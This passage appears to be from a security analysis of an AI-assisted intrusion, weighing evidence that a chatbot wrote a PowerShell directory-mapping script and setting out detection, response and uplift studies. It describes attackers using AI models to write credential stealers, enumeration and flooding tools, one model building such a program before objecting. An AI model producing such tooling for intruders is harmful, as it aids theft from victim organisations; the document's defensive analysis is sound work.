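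In the invented example's terms, an alarm from this detector would have a likelihood ratio of about 48, because it flags 48 percent of AI-involved files and 1 percent of human files. The alarm alone would move an investigator from even odds to a 98 percent probability that AI was involved. No alarm would be much weaker evidence, with a ratio of about 0.5, and would lower the probability from even odds to roughly 34 percent. An alarm from a detector that flags everything has a ratio of 1 and provides no evidence.

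Those figures apply to files like the ones in the test, which came from public repositories. Xu and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound and warn that in the worst language the false-alarm rate was about ten times the overall rate. A security company that wanted to rely on such a detector would first have to test it on PowerShell scripts, including ones that administrators and intruders wrote before chatbots existed.

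Xu and colleagues' detector also separated AI-involved files from human ones better when it scored only the comments than when it scored only the code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* traces most of the gap between human and AI code to how things are named. Huntress's two strongest clues, the title and the server name, are also labels rather than logic, which is a problem because labels remain in a script when someone else copies it.

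### Who prompted the model, and which model it was

News reports tend to answer three separate questions together: whether a model wrote the script, whether this intruder prompted it, and which model it was. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), a study of who or what wrote C programs, also separates some of these questions. It treats telling human from AI code, spotting code that a human and an AI wrote together, and naming the model as different tasks.

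In an earlier case, from March 2024, a criminal group known as TA547 posed as the retail company Metro and sent false invoices to dozens of organisations in Germany. The attachment led to a PowerShell script that loaded Rhadamanthys, a program that steals information. The email security company Proofpoint found the campaign, and its *Security Brief* noted that the script had grammatically correct and very specific comments above each component. Proofpoint wrote that such comments were typical of language models but unusual in code by criminals or legitimate programmers.

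Proofpoint suggested that TA547 had used an AI model to write or rewrite the script, or had copied it from someone else who had used one, but said that AI authorship is "difficult to confirm". Proofpoint had roughly the same kind of evidence as Huntress had two years later, and its wording is a better example for incident reports to follow.

All three of Proofpoint's possibilities remain open for Untitled1.ps1. The evidence suggests that a model produced all or much of the text, but does not show whether the model started from scratch. "FULLY FIXED" would fit an old human-written script that somebody had given to a chatbot to repair, in which case a person may have chosen some of the features that Huntress credits to the AI.

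The evidence that this intruder did the prompting is weaker. Huntress can know only that it has not seen the script before, so its claim that the script "has never existed before" does not rule out a copy from elsewhere. The default file name suggests an improvised file more than a finished product from a criminal supplier, but the intruder could have pasted a script from a forum or an accomplice into a blank editor window. An intruder who had never seen the prompt would be just as likely to leave the server name unedited.

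The timing also raises doubt about the conversation that Huntress describes. The intruder ran the script within minutes of logging in, and Ang and Agha mention only one version. Anyone who fixed the script by pasting errors back into a chat would have needed a directory to test earlier versions against, and probably did most of that work before this login, in a lab or on another victim's network.

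Script block logging could help because it would record failed versions of a script as well as the final one. A series of progressively repaired scripts run under the same login would be strong evidence that the intruder was developing the tool himself. Huntress saw something similar in 2025, when one attacker put successive versions of password-stealing scripts on victims' machines until one worked. An investigator who finds a script like Untitled1.ps1 should look for earlier versions, including in other customers' logs.

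The clues also don't identify a particular model, because chatbots from different companies produce progress messages and example server names. Detectors would be little help. When Orel and colleagues tested detectors on attributing code to one of 11 families of models or to a human, the best scored about 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. It recognised code from the two OpenAI models in the test about 81 percent of the time, but it often confused Google's Gemini with Google's Gemma and classified nearly half of the StarCoder family's code as human. Across all the detectors, the average score for models absent from the training data was below 0.05. An investigator with only the script should not name a model in the report.

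## Detecting and stopping directory mapping by code never seen before

Huntress had not seen Untitled1.ps1 before 3 June, and probably no other security company had either. Huntress draws the broad lesson that defenders should "abandon rigid, signature-based thinking" and watch for behaviour instead. This advice fits the script well but the rest of the intrusion less well, because the intruder's other two programs were already publicly known.

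### Why a signature misses a one-off script

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file's contents. Identical files give the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Antivirus software can compare a new file's hash with those of known malware almost instantly, and a match is rarely a mistake. But this works only if somebody has already caught an identical file.

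A string signature is a piece of text that analysts expect to find in every copy of a tool, such as the name of an unusual function. It still works after an attacker changes other parts of the file. But analysts need an earlier sample to write one, and a script that a language model has just produced for one job may share no distinctive text with any earlier tool. Huntress contrasts Untitled1.ps1 with SharpHound, BloodHound's data collector, which security tools detect as soon as it reaches a machine.

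Now that the script is public, any security company can write a signature for it, for example from its boastful title. The signature would catch an intruder who reuses the file, which could happen if the script came from a forum or an accomplice, but not one who asks a model for a similar script.

The weakness in signatures that Huntress describes is real, but attackers could get past signatures before they had AI. In a test that CISA described in August 2026, its staff altered a copy of BloodHound so that it no longer matched the endpoint software's signatures, then used it to map a government organisation's directory, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026).

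### Whether defenders should abandon signatures

Of the three tools in the June intrusion, only the script was new. Huntress calls SharpShares "a known enumeration tool", so a signature could have flagged it when it arrived on the server. The other program, s5cmd, is legitimate software, so antivirus products have no reason to block it everywhere. An organisation that never uses it could still easily set an alert for its name or hash.

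Both alerts would have come late, because the intruder deployed s5cmd about half an hour after the mapping, and SharpShares later still. A defender who relied on signatures alone would have learned of the intrusion when the copying was about to start or had already happened. The mapping was the earliest step after the login that a defender could have noticed, which is a better reason to watch behaviour than the script's novelty.

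Huntress also exaggerates how much defenders depend on signatures. It opens its post by saying that defenders have relied for years on both the signatures and the behaviours of common attack tools, but its later section on detection mentions only hashes and strings. EDR products already monitor behaviour. In CISA's test, the attackers at a water utility were exposed by an alert that a program had loaded an unexpected DLL, a file of code that programs can share. Because that alert describes an action, it would work on a program nobody had seen before. compliancehub.wiki (2026) nevertheless calls it "an out-of-the-box signature", so people in the trade don't always use the word in Huntress's narrow sense.

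Huntress sells the monitoring it recommends. A customer who took its advice literally would give up signatures, which are inexpensive and produce few false alarms. It makes more sense to keep signatures for the tools that intruders reuse, and to stop treating the absence of a match as evidence that a script is harmless.

### An experiment on changed code and unchanged behaviour

Huntress's claim that AI changes a script's syntax but not its behaviour rests on one incident. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on a larger scale by comparing AI-written malware with real malware that did the same job.

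The researchers assembled 817 malicious PowerShell scripts and 1,127 single-line commands, each with a plain-language description. They trained four small language models on most of the collection and kept 15 percent of the scripts and 10 percent of the commands for testing. Nearly half of these 236 test samples were single-line commands. The models received the descriptions of the test samples and wrote their own versions.

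The researchers then ran each AI-written sample and its real counterpart in separate virtual machines, simulated computers that they could restore to the same clean state every time. They switched off the machines' defences to learn what the code did, not whether Windows would block it. They recorded events such as programs starting, files changing and network connections opening, along with the PowerShell code logged in event 4104. They checked these records against 198 rules written in Sigma, a public format for detection rules.

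The comparison depended on which rules each version triggered. The researchers left out 24 samples whose real version triggered none, which left 212. For each pair they calculated the Jaccard index:

number of rules that both versions triggered ÷ number of rules that at least one version triggered

Suppose the real script triggers rules A, B, C and D, and the AI-written one triggers A, B, C and E. They share three of the five rules triggered in total, so the index is 3/5, or 60 percent.

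The best model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had a median index of 84.5 percent. In 48.4 percent of cases, its version triggered exactly the same rules as the original. The other three models' versions did so in 46.6, 41.3 and 30.8 percent of cases. The median mismatch was one rule that only one of the two versions triggered. When the researchers compressed the models to run on weaker hardware, the DeepSeek model's exact matches fell to 35.9 percent.

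Pianese and colleagues also compared the text of each pair using three standard similarity measures. They report that the AI-written code often diverged from the original while still behaving as intended. This supports the main part of Huntress's claim. Rewriting a script does not by itself hide what the script does, and one good alert is enough for a defender to start an investigation, even if other rules don't match.

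The study's support for the claim is limited, however, because the models worked from step-by-step descriptions of the real malware, including the parts of Windows that it used. Similar behaviour was therefore partly built into the experiment. An attacker who asks a model only for a result might get a script that achieves it in a different way and triggers different rules.

The rules also don't measure behaviour alone. Twenty-eight of them use PowerShell's own log, which records the text of code, and one of the paper's example rules matches a particular string in that text. Pianese and colleagues describe the rules as "signatures crafted by the security research community". Like a file signature, a behavioural rule is a fixed pattern that somebody has to think of in advance, but it describes events instead of a file.

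The test barely covered directory mapping. Only 12 of the 198 rules covered discovery, the category that includes enumeration. All 198 were rated high or critical, but administrators routinely list directories, so that activity alone rarely warrants such a rating. The test machine ran Windows 10, and the paper mentions no domain controller for a script to query. The study provides reasonable evidence that rules of this kind still work after a change of wording, but little evidence about whether they would catch a script like Untitled1.ps1.

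### Where to look for the mapping

A defender could look for the June sequence at five points, from the logging that must already be in place to the arrival of the upload tool. Detection at each point will also produce alerts about legitimate work.

**Logging**

Defenders have to turn on logging before the intruder arrives and copy the logs off the server. Script block logging records the text of the code, and the domain controllers record who queried the directory. A simple rule could search the logged code for commands that list users and groups. It would also match inventory scripts, security audits and the reports that administrators ask each other for on forums, so it is more useful for investigating an alert than for raising one.

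**Bulk queries from an unusual machine or account**

If an administrator turns on the logging, domain controllers can record the directory searches they answer as event 1644. A useful rule compares each account and machine with its own history. If a server has looked up a few names a day for a year and then requests every user, computer and group within minutes, it deserves attention whatever code it is running. False alarms come from new inventory software, security scanners, migrations and administrators working from an unfamiliar machine. The rule would also work poorly if the stolen account belonged to someone who lists the directory every week.

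An alert is much less useful if nobody can tell which machine sent the query. Some searches pass through an intermediary service on the domain controller, and Huntress' *From Code to Coverage (Part 5B)* tests ways to trace them to their source. One method uses the port number to match the search to Windows' record of the network connection. It fails if the connection has been open so long that newer events have overwritten its record, unless a SIEM has kept a copy. The other method matches the two records by time, because the connection record appeared about 60 to 80 milliseconds before the search record. On a busy domain controller, several machines could connect within that window, so a match by time alone is weaker evidence.

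Huntress' *From Code to Coverage (Part 3)* examines SDFlags, another setting visible in the query logs. It specifies which security details of a directory object the domain controller should return, such as its owner and who has permission to change it. Tools such as BloodHound need those details to map routes to an administrator's account, so a rule can detect them by looking for distinctive SDFlags values in their requests. Untitled1.ps1 was a cruder script with a similar purpose, but the files it produced do not include a list of permissions, so this rule would probably have missed it.

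**Reads of important groups, and decoy groups**

Most security teams raise an alert when someone joins Domain Admins, the group that controls a domain, but almost none do when someone checks who is in it. *The Quiet Phase* (Collins, 2026), a guide from the security consultancy TrustedSec, explains how to detect these checks with features already in Windows. An administrator turns on auditing of directory access on every domain controller, then adds an audit entry to each important group. Collins finds that many organisations have turned on the auditing, but almost none have added the entries.

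With both in place, the domain controller logs event 4662 whenever someone reads the group's member list, or event 4799 for certain built-in groups such as Administrators. Event 4662 records the account and the group but not the address the request came from. The investigator has to look up that address in the matching login record, event 4624, on the same domain controller.

Legitimate activity can create many of these records. Collins's examples are directory synchronisation software, Microsoft Exchange, inventory and monitoring tools, and administrators opening a group to look at it. He says automated tasks on a large network can produce thousands of records a day. He advises planning for the volume before adding the audit entries, since the events take up space in the security log and can raise the cost of a SIEM.

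Decoy groups, which Collins calls honeypot groups, avoid much of this noise. A decoy has a tempting name and no real function, so no person or program has a reason to look up its members specifically. Looking them up is therefore a far stronger sign of an intruder than looking up the members of Domain Admins. Software that copies the whole directory will still read the decoy, so the defender has to identify the accounts that software uses and exclude them from the alert. The exclusions should be narrow, because an intruder who takes over an excluded account would not trigger the alert.

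This auditing might not have caught Untitled1.ps1. Collins's audit entries record reads of a group's members, and Huntress says that the script exported groups but not whether it also read their members. A rule for bulk queries does not depend on that detail.

Permissions can also serve as decoys. Airbus Protect's *Active Directory* (2023) describes planting special permissions in the directory to detect enumeration. These are riskier than decoy groups because the same kinds of permission can give an attacker a lasting way to take over the directory. An empty group is a safer start for an organisation without specialist staff.

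**The archive**

Sysmon, a free Microsoft monitoring tool, and most EDR products can record new files, so a defender can set an alert for when PowerShell creates a zip archive. This alert is poor on its own because backup jobs, software installers and log-collection scripts routinely create archives. It is more useful when limited to archives that appear soon after a bulk directory query from the same machine. In June, the script both queried the directory and created the archive, so a combined alert would have come well before s5cmd was used.

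**The first use of an upload tool**

A server that has never run s5cmd has no obvious reason to start running it at the end of a remote login session. The rule needs a list of the programs each machine normally runs. According to IntelFusions, CISA recommends that organisations keep a baseline of normal activity to filter alerts. Developers trying a new tool, backup projects and administrators moving a large set of files cause false alarms, but these should be rare on servers whose work seldom changes. This is the last of the five points, and the defender may have only seconds before files start to leave.

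### How often defenders miss the mapping

CISA's test offers some evidence on this question. A red team, a group of testers who attack an organisation with its consent, used similar methods against two American organisations at the same time, one in the government sector and the other a water and wastewater utility. CISA published the comparison on 25 August 2026 as "A Tale of Two SOCs" (security operations centres).

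At the government organisation, the red team got into four workstations with phishing emails, then used the altered copy of BloodHound to collect lists of users, computers, groups and permissions. Nobody responded to the collection or to anything that followed. The red team later read the security staff's email to check whether they had noticed.

The organisation's tools did produce alerts. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated*, quotes CISA's finding that thousands of false positives, some rated more severe, "obscured the alerts triggered by red team activity". The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) adds that staff looked at one genuine alert, from a server that managed other computers, but couldn't work out who owned the server and dismissed it as a false positive.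 The organisation had several security centres using different endpoint products, and none could see the others' alerts.

The water utility's staff took 2, 10 and 20 minutes to isolate the three workstations that the red team had entered. CISA then had to ask its contacts there for access so that the test could continue. With that access, the red team still took control of the domain, using a password left in a readable file. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, quotes CISA as saying that the red team achieved full domain compromise at both organizations, so Starks's account, in which the utility foiled the follow-up attempts, is too generous.

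The utility caught an attempt to map its cloud accounts using two kinds of rule. A signature rule matched the name that the mapping tool AzureHound sends in its web requests, and a behavioural rule flagged an abnormal number of requests. Because it had the behavioural rule, the utility didn't depend on the attacker leaving the tool's name unchanged.

This evidence does not show how often defenders miss enumeration. It covers only two organisations, and both had asked for the test. The utility caught the initial intrusion before the red team could map its internal directory unnoticed, so the clearest evidence about enumeration is a single miss at the other organisation, where alerts were arriving but staff were not acting on them. Another detection rule would have been of little use there unless somebody had first reduced the noise.

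### Why a rule that is usually wrong can still be useful

Analysts stop paying attention to a rule when almost all of its alerts are false. In an invented example, a rule for bulk directory queries raises one false alert a day and always catches the one real intrusion the organisation suffers each year. Over a year, 365 of its 366 alerts are false. An analyst who closed every alert without reading it would be correct more than 99.7 percent of the time but would miss the only intrusion.

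The rule could also require a second suspicious event, such as a read of a decoy group within the same hour. If that event follows a harmless bulk query only once in 1,000 times, false alerts fall from 365 a year to 0.365, or about one every three years. If the event always occurs in a real intrusion, about 73 percent of the remaining alerts are real.

The calculation holds only if harmless bulk queries do not make the second event more likely. Archive creation might not meet this condition, since a monthly audit script could list the directory and then zip the results, as Untitled1.ps1 did. If one harmless query in ten is followed by archive creation, the combined rule is far less useful.

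| What raises the alert | False alerts a year | Real alerts a year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk query alone | 365 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Bulk query and an event that accompanies 1 in 1,000 harmless queries | 0.365 | 1 | 73% |
| Bulk query and an event that accompanies 1 in 10 harmless queries | 36.5 | 1 | 2.7% |

Requiring a second event also misses some intrusions. If intruders read the decoy group only half the time, the combined rule catches one intrusion every two years instead of one a year. The defender can keep the bulk-query rule running at low priority, so that investigators can check its alerts but nobody is interrupted by them.

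The choice of second event also affects how soon the alert arrives. Pairing the bulk query with the first use of s5cmd would produce a very reliable alert, but in June it would have come half an hour after the mapping, when the intruder was ready to copy files. Pairing the query with an unusual VPN login or a decoy read would produce an alert sooner. An organisation could use the earlier alert to call an analyst and the later one to cut off the server automatically.

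### Breaking the chain before the upload

The intrusion began with a working password. If the account did not already have multifactor login, which requires something besides the password, such as a security key, adding it might have stopped the intrusion there. Multifactor login has to cover the VPN, remote desktop logins and every account that can use them. In CISA's test, the water utility had exempted an account that synchronised its internal directory with the cloud, and the red team used that account's password to log in to the cloud portal. An automatic alert led the staff to block it.

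An organisation can also limit remote desktop sessions on servers to named administrators who connect through a single, closely watched machine, since few employees need such sessions. This would have stopped the June intruder if the stolen account belonged to an ordinary employee, but perhaps not if it belonged to an administrator. Passwords in readable files also weaken this control. The red team reached a closely guarded machine at the water utility with credentials it had found on another computer.

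Allow-listing lets a computer run only approved software. On a server with a fixed job, it could have blocked both s5cmd and SharpShares without anyone having to recognise them as dangerous. It also blocks scripts nobody has seen before, since nobody has approved them. The list has to cover scripts as well as programs, because PowerShell itself will nearly always be on it. It also needs upkeep, and administrators who write scripts every day may find it hard to work with.

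No practical control would have stopped the intruder from reading the directory, because any ordinary account can read it. But an organisation can make the map less useful by fixing the weaknesses it would reveal. At the government organisation, the red team used two faulty settings to get from an ordinary user's workstation to control of the domain. One let any user add computers to the directory, and the other let users request login certificates in someone else's name. *Active Directory Remains Focus for Attackers* (gHale, 2026) reports that CISA and its partners updated their joint guidance on such attacks in September 2026, and that the guidance describes 17 common techniques for compromising Active Directory.

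Limits on outbound connections could have stopped the theft even after every other defence had failed. Many servers do not need to contact arbitrary internet addresses. The red team's attempt to connect out from the utility's guarded machine failed because the machine had no outbound internet access, and staff then isolated it. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), about an earlier test, criticised an organisation for relying too heavily on endpoint software and having too little network-level protection.

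The limit is harder to apply to s5cmd, because many companies use Amazon's storage themselves and cannot block it. They would have to allow connections only from the servers that need them, and preferably only to their own storage. Capping how much data a server can send would slow a large theft, but it might also interrupt backups and would do little to protect a small set of valuable files.

The best control against SharpShares is to give each account access only to the shared folders it needs. Tighter permissions would have left the intruder with a shorter list of folders and less to steal.

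### What half an hour demands of responders

Collins writes that reconnaissance often happens days or weeks before an attacker changes a group's membership. In June, the defenders had roughly half an hour between the mapping and the arrival of s5cmd. The following invented timetable shows how quickly a competent team could use up that half hour.

| Step | Minutes taken | Minutes since the mapping |
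|---|---|---|
| Logs reach the SIEM | 3 | 3 |
| The rule runs and raises an alert | 5 | 8 |
| An analyst opens the alert | 7 | 15 |
| The analyst checks the account and the server's owner | 8 | 23 |
| The analyst isolates the server | 2 | 25 |

This team succeeds with five minutes to spare. If the analyst had to wait ten minutes for permission, the server would go offline after 35 minutes, when the intruder already had the upload tool in place. A team that reviews alerts every morning would be too late.

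The water utility's times of 2, 10 and 20 minutes suggest that half an hour is achievable. But its staff were isolating workstations, and taking a server offline can stop work across an organisation. That decision is easier if the organisation has already agreed who can make it, and if analysts can look up what each server does and whom to call about it. At the government organisation, analysts had limited authority and no written procedure for escalating an alert.

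An analyst who is unsure can begin with a less drastic step, such as blocking the server's outbound connections, which would stop most uploads while leaving many internal services running. Disabling the account would help too, but the analyst also has to end the remote session, because a user already logged in may be able to keep working.

A slower response would still have had some value. s5cmd arrived after half an hour, and Huntress does not say how long the copying then took. After the copying, the intruder ran SharpShares to look for more files. Cutting off the server at that point would have been too late to stop the first theft but might have prevented a second.

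## Judging how much the AI helped the attacker

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more an attacker achieves with AI than with the tools available without it. A language model can write every line of a script and still provide no uplift. The uplift in the 3 June intrusion can't be measured because nobody knows what the same intruder would have done on the same server without a language model.

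*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. AI can also waste people's time or lead them into mistakes, which is negative uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that uplift is a clear concept only once a researcher has described the actor and his motives and resources. An intruder with a folder of hacking tools gains less from a generated script than one who has only a stolen password.

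How much the AI helped also depends on what counts as help. A generated script could speed up the mapping, improve the map or make the intruder harder to catch. It could also encourage someone to attempt an intrusion they would otherwise not have tried. A script that speeds up the mapping might still be easy to detect.

### What the intruder could have used instead

The fair comparison for judging the AI's help is with an intruder who downloads a free tool for mapping Active Directory, rather than one who types every query by hand. Such tools existed before language models could write a working script. Huntress names BloodHound and PowerSploit, a collection of PowerShell attack scripts, among the tools defenders already know. ADRecon produces much the same spreadsheets as Untitled1.ps1.

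Compared with that baseline, the script did little to reduce the skill the intruder needed. Running a downloaded tool is about as hard as running a pasted script, and he showed he could do it later in the same session, when he ran SharpShares and set it to skip the administrative shares. BloodHound's graphs take some understanding to read, and a beginner might prefer plain lists, but ADRecon also produces those.

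Using AI may not have saved the attacker time either. If Huntress is right that he kept pasting errors back into a chat, he spent time on repairs that a finished tool would not have needed. He probably made these repairs before he logged in, so they did not slow the intrusion itself, but a downloaded tool would also have been ready by then.

The strongest reason to think the AI helped the attacker is that no security product had a signature for the script. An intruder without AI can get the same advantage by altering a known tool, as CISA's red team did with BloodHound, but must understand the code well enough not to break it. People who lack that skill can get a new script from a language model.

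Whether this helped in June depends on what security software the server was running, which Huntress does not describe. Huntress does not report that anything blocked SharpShares, which was already a known tool. If the server's software let SharpShares run, it might also have let a well-known directory mapper such as SharpHound run, in which case the new script didn't help the intruder. But SharpHound is much more notorious than SharpShares, so a product could easily recognise SharpHound and miss SharpShares.

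If the intruder chose the script over BloodHound, he also gave up a map of routes to administrators' accounts and got plain lists instead.

### Whether Huntress contradicts itself

Huntress writes that AI "isn't changing the game" in this incident, then concludes the same post by saying that vibe coding "lowers the barrier to entry for cybercrime". Both statements can be true, because the first is about how this attack unfolded and the second is about how many people can carry one out. If AI doubled the number of people capable of this kind of attack, each attack would still look the same as before.

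The June incident is the only one in the post, and it is poor evidence that AI lowers the barrier to attacks like this. The intruder had a working password and a way into the network, and knew of a fast tool for copying files out and another for finding shared folders. None of that came from the script. Huntress says vibe coding helps "mediocre" and "unsophisticated" people, but the main sign of low skill in this case is the server name left unedited in the code. A competent intruder in a hurry might have left it there too, since the script would probably never reach that line.

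In the post's conclusion, Huntress also credits vibe coding with "highly capable, evasive tooling". But it calls this script noisy and says that it does not try to hide what it does, so "evasive" can only mean that the script had no signature. Huntress also says that AI lets attackers do damage "faster than ever", but gives no timings from comparable attacks without AI.

Huntress's review of 2025 contains a sharper conflict. It lists a lower barrier for less-skilled operators among the typical features of AI-assisted attacks, but says of one failed attack that "adversary skill gaps cannot be compensated for by AI". If AI could never make up for missing skill, it would not lower the barrier. A more modest claim, that AI helps unskilled people start an attack more than it helps them finish one, would avoid the conflict.

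### Huntress's cases from 2025

The Huntress review describes four cases in which the company suspected AI-written code, and they give some support to that modest claim.

In one case, an intruder guessed a remote desktop login and ran a PowerShell script to steal credentials, but Huntress ended the session before the intruder got any further. In another, at a non-profit, the intruder had already moved between machines when he tried to run a script aimed at passwords in the Veeam backup software, but the script failed to run.

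A third attacker needed three attempts to get a working script. His first was meant to steal QuickBooks accounting credentials and send them through the messaging service Telegram, but it contained no code for sending anything. A day later he produced a version for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. He changed the web addresses but not the search pattern, so the script reported Coinbase results while still looking for QuickBooks data, and it collected nothing. His next script, aimed at customers of Chase bank, worked.

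The remaining case was a malicious Chrome extension that could take screenshots, copy login cookies and list the victim's downloads. Huntress describes it as fully featured.

Huntress treats the failures as evidence that AI does not replace skill, but they could equally be evidence that AI helped the attacker. He did not notice that his Coinbase script was searching for QuickBooks data, so he probably could not have written any of the three scripts himself. Without AI he might have had no tool, or he might have bought a better one from another criminal. By the third attempt he had a working credential stealer, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI cannot compensate for a lack of skill.

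The four cases also can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Investigators are more likely to suspect AI when a script is clumsy, so the cases might leave out competent attackers who tidied up a model's output.

### What attackers' own files show about skill

Huntress had to infer from the finished scripts how the attackers used AI. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, had better evidence for a study it published in August 2026. Many AI coding tools save a log of prompts on the user's computer, and Talos collected such logs and related files from people engaged in malicious work. It concluded that a person's existing skill largely determines what they get out of AI.

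One person in the study wanted software to flood websites with traffic until they failed. His questions showed little understanding of programming, but the model built him a working program. He then struggled to repair and extend it, partly because the model had begun to object. He already seemed to control almost 2,000 hijacked Android televisions before he had the program to direct them in an attack.

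Another ran a bulk-email operation. Talos rated him intermediate to advanced at running mail systems but novice to intermediate as a developer. He often told the AI only what result he wanted, and it built and ran a platform that supported tens of millions of records. The platform was unreliable. The signatures that let Gmail and other services verify where a message came from were broken throughout the period the logs covered, and a substantial share of the sessions went on fixing problems that the AI's earlier changes had caused. Talos still judged that AI had significantly expanded the operator's reach. He contributed much of the design, and he knew enough about email to notice when the statistics were impossible.

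A credential thief in the study had a similar mix of abilities. Talos rated him an intermediate operator but a novice-to-intermediate developer. He used AI to expand publicly available attack code into a system for harvesting passwords and source code. One of its folders held 3,048 stolen files. Some of the system's features did not work as labeled, and Talos saw no sign that he could find new vulnerabilities himself.

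These examples suggest that "skilled" and "unskilled" are too coarse as categories. AI helped most when people knew what they wanted and could recognise a bad result, but could not write the code. The June intruder may fit that description, since they seem to have known how a data theft proceeds and could have been weak only at scripting.

Talos judged each person's skill and results from the same prompts and programs, so the method itself creates some of the connection between the two. Talos also didn't compare these attackers with similar ones working without AI. The study is good evidence of how attackers use AI, but it doesn't measure how much worse they would have done without it.

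The largest claim of AI helping a weak attacker comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker found firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet and logged in with weak or reused passwords where no second login factor was required, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls themselves.

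AWS could see his methods because he had left plans, code and victims' data on a publicly accessible server. He used at least two commercial AI services to plan, program and write reports. AWS rated his own ability as low to medium and judged that the campaign would previously have needed a significantly larger and more skilled team.

He went on to take over the Active Directory of several organisations, in some cases copying the complete database of credentials. But he mostly failed when the simplest automated route did not work. He noted that some services were already patched and some ports were closed. He could not debug a failed exploit, and he tended to move on to an easier victim.

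One of the FortiGate attacker's programs resembled Untitled1.ps1. It surveyed a victim's internal network and identified the domain controllers, and AWS noted that its author had put more effort into formatting than into function. It also failed in unusual conditions. Huntress found one script on one server, and a single program of this kind adds little to what is freely available. The FortiGate attacker had dozens of AI-written scripts covering every stage of his work, which made it practical for one person to handle hundreds of victims.

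AWS's estimate of the team he would have needed is still a judgment. Criminals automated password guessing long before chatbots, so a person of modest ability could probably have broken into many of the same firewalls without AI. There is stronger reason to think AI helped him in the later stages, where he had to sort stolen settings and plan his next moves in many unfamiliar networks.

### An attack that changed overnight

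*How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (Symantec, 12 November 2026) describes a September 2026 intrusion in which attackers inside the retailer's network worked by hand one day and apparently with AI the next. The case is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of AI's help in a real intrusion.

Activity on the retailer's web server began on 21 September with a short burst of commands, followed by a gap of about 12 hours. On 22 September the attackers were clearly typing commands by hand. They misspelled some, corrected them within seconds, and kept returning to a program the retailer's security software had already blocked. Their commands looked entirely different the next day.

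| | 22 September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 110 distinct actions | About 50 scripts in roughly two hours |
| Typical length | About 45 characters | More than 500 characters |
| Typing errors | Three | None |
| Response to obstacles | Ran the same blocked program five times in about 20 minutes | Paused for two to eight minutes, then changed strategy |
| Result | Security software stopped every payload | Ran commands on a second server |

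The scripts of 23 September labelled each part of their output and limited its length, which would suit somebody copying results into a chat window. Some opened with comments that stated a hypothesis, referred to earlier results and revised a previous conclusion. People rarely write such comments in a command they will use once. About ten minutes after the attackers first queried monitoring software on the web server, they were using one of its components to run commands on another machine. Symantec notes that none of the techniques were new, but credits AI with the speed at which the attackers found a complicated workaround.

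Symantec has high confidence that the attackers used AI, but only moderate confidence that a person was passing text between the AI and the server. It inferred the person's role from the timing, because the scripts always arrived at least seven seconds apart and an autonomous program would probably have sent some in rapid bursts. Symantec could not identify the model. Neither confidence level covers uplift, meaning whether the attackers would have succeeded without AI.

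A change of operator could explain much of the improvement. Somebody more capable may have taken over on the second day and brought their own AI tool, and would then deserve part of the credit. Symantec's other evidence makes this more plausible. Similar labelled scripts had run on three of the retailer's database servers on 18 September, four days before the hand-typed commands. An attacker who already had an AI model had little reason to spend a day retyping commands that did not work, but a group in which only some members used AI might well do so. The comments in the scripts also changed style between the two periods, which Symantec suggests may mean more than one model, though it would also fit more than one person.

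The scripts of 18 September also make the breakthrough look smaller. If the same group ran them, it had reached other servers in the network before it got stuck on the web server, and on 23 September it gained only a new route from one machine to another.

Even if one person did everything, he started the second day knowing what had failed on the first, and he might have found the route by hand with a few more hours. Symantec also chose this case from dozens of AI-assisted attacks, and an attacker who suddenly succeeds after turning to AI makes a better story than one who stays stuck.

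Two related intrusions, in July and August, showed no signs of AI, although the August attackers used the same staging server as the retailer's attackers. These intrusions could be compared with the retailer case only if the victims' defences were similar. The retailer case is reasonable evidence that AI can let a stalled attacker continue within minutes, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often that happens or how much time AI saves.

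Even this imperfect comparison isn't possible for the June intrusion, because Huntress describes no obstacle that stopped the intruder and no period in which he worked without the script.

### What controlled trials have measured

A randomised trial addresses the problem of a changed operator by assigning AI access at random. If the groups are large enough, they should be similar apart from that access.

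*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant trial for unskilled attackers. The research organisation RAND ran it for the UK AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants were either novices or people with technical backgrounds. Half could use leading chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. They attempted three chains of tasks, each representing a complete attack.

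Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times faster than novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times faster than those without it. The uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant, so chance could have produced them.

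That does not show that AI had no effect. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each group had 40 novices, and 40 percent finished without AI and 58 percent with it. The margin of error on the 18-point difference would be about plus or minus 22 points. The true effect could be anything from slight harm to a 40-point gain, so a trial of this size could easily miss a real benefit. The speed figures have another weakness because they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, the two groups of finishers differed in skill.

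Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people basic skills, or enough encouragement to continue, but helped less with the later steps. This finding is the best available support for the modest version of Huntress's claim about the barrier to entry.

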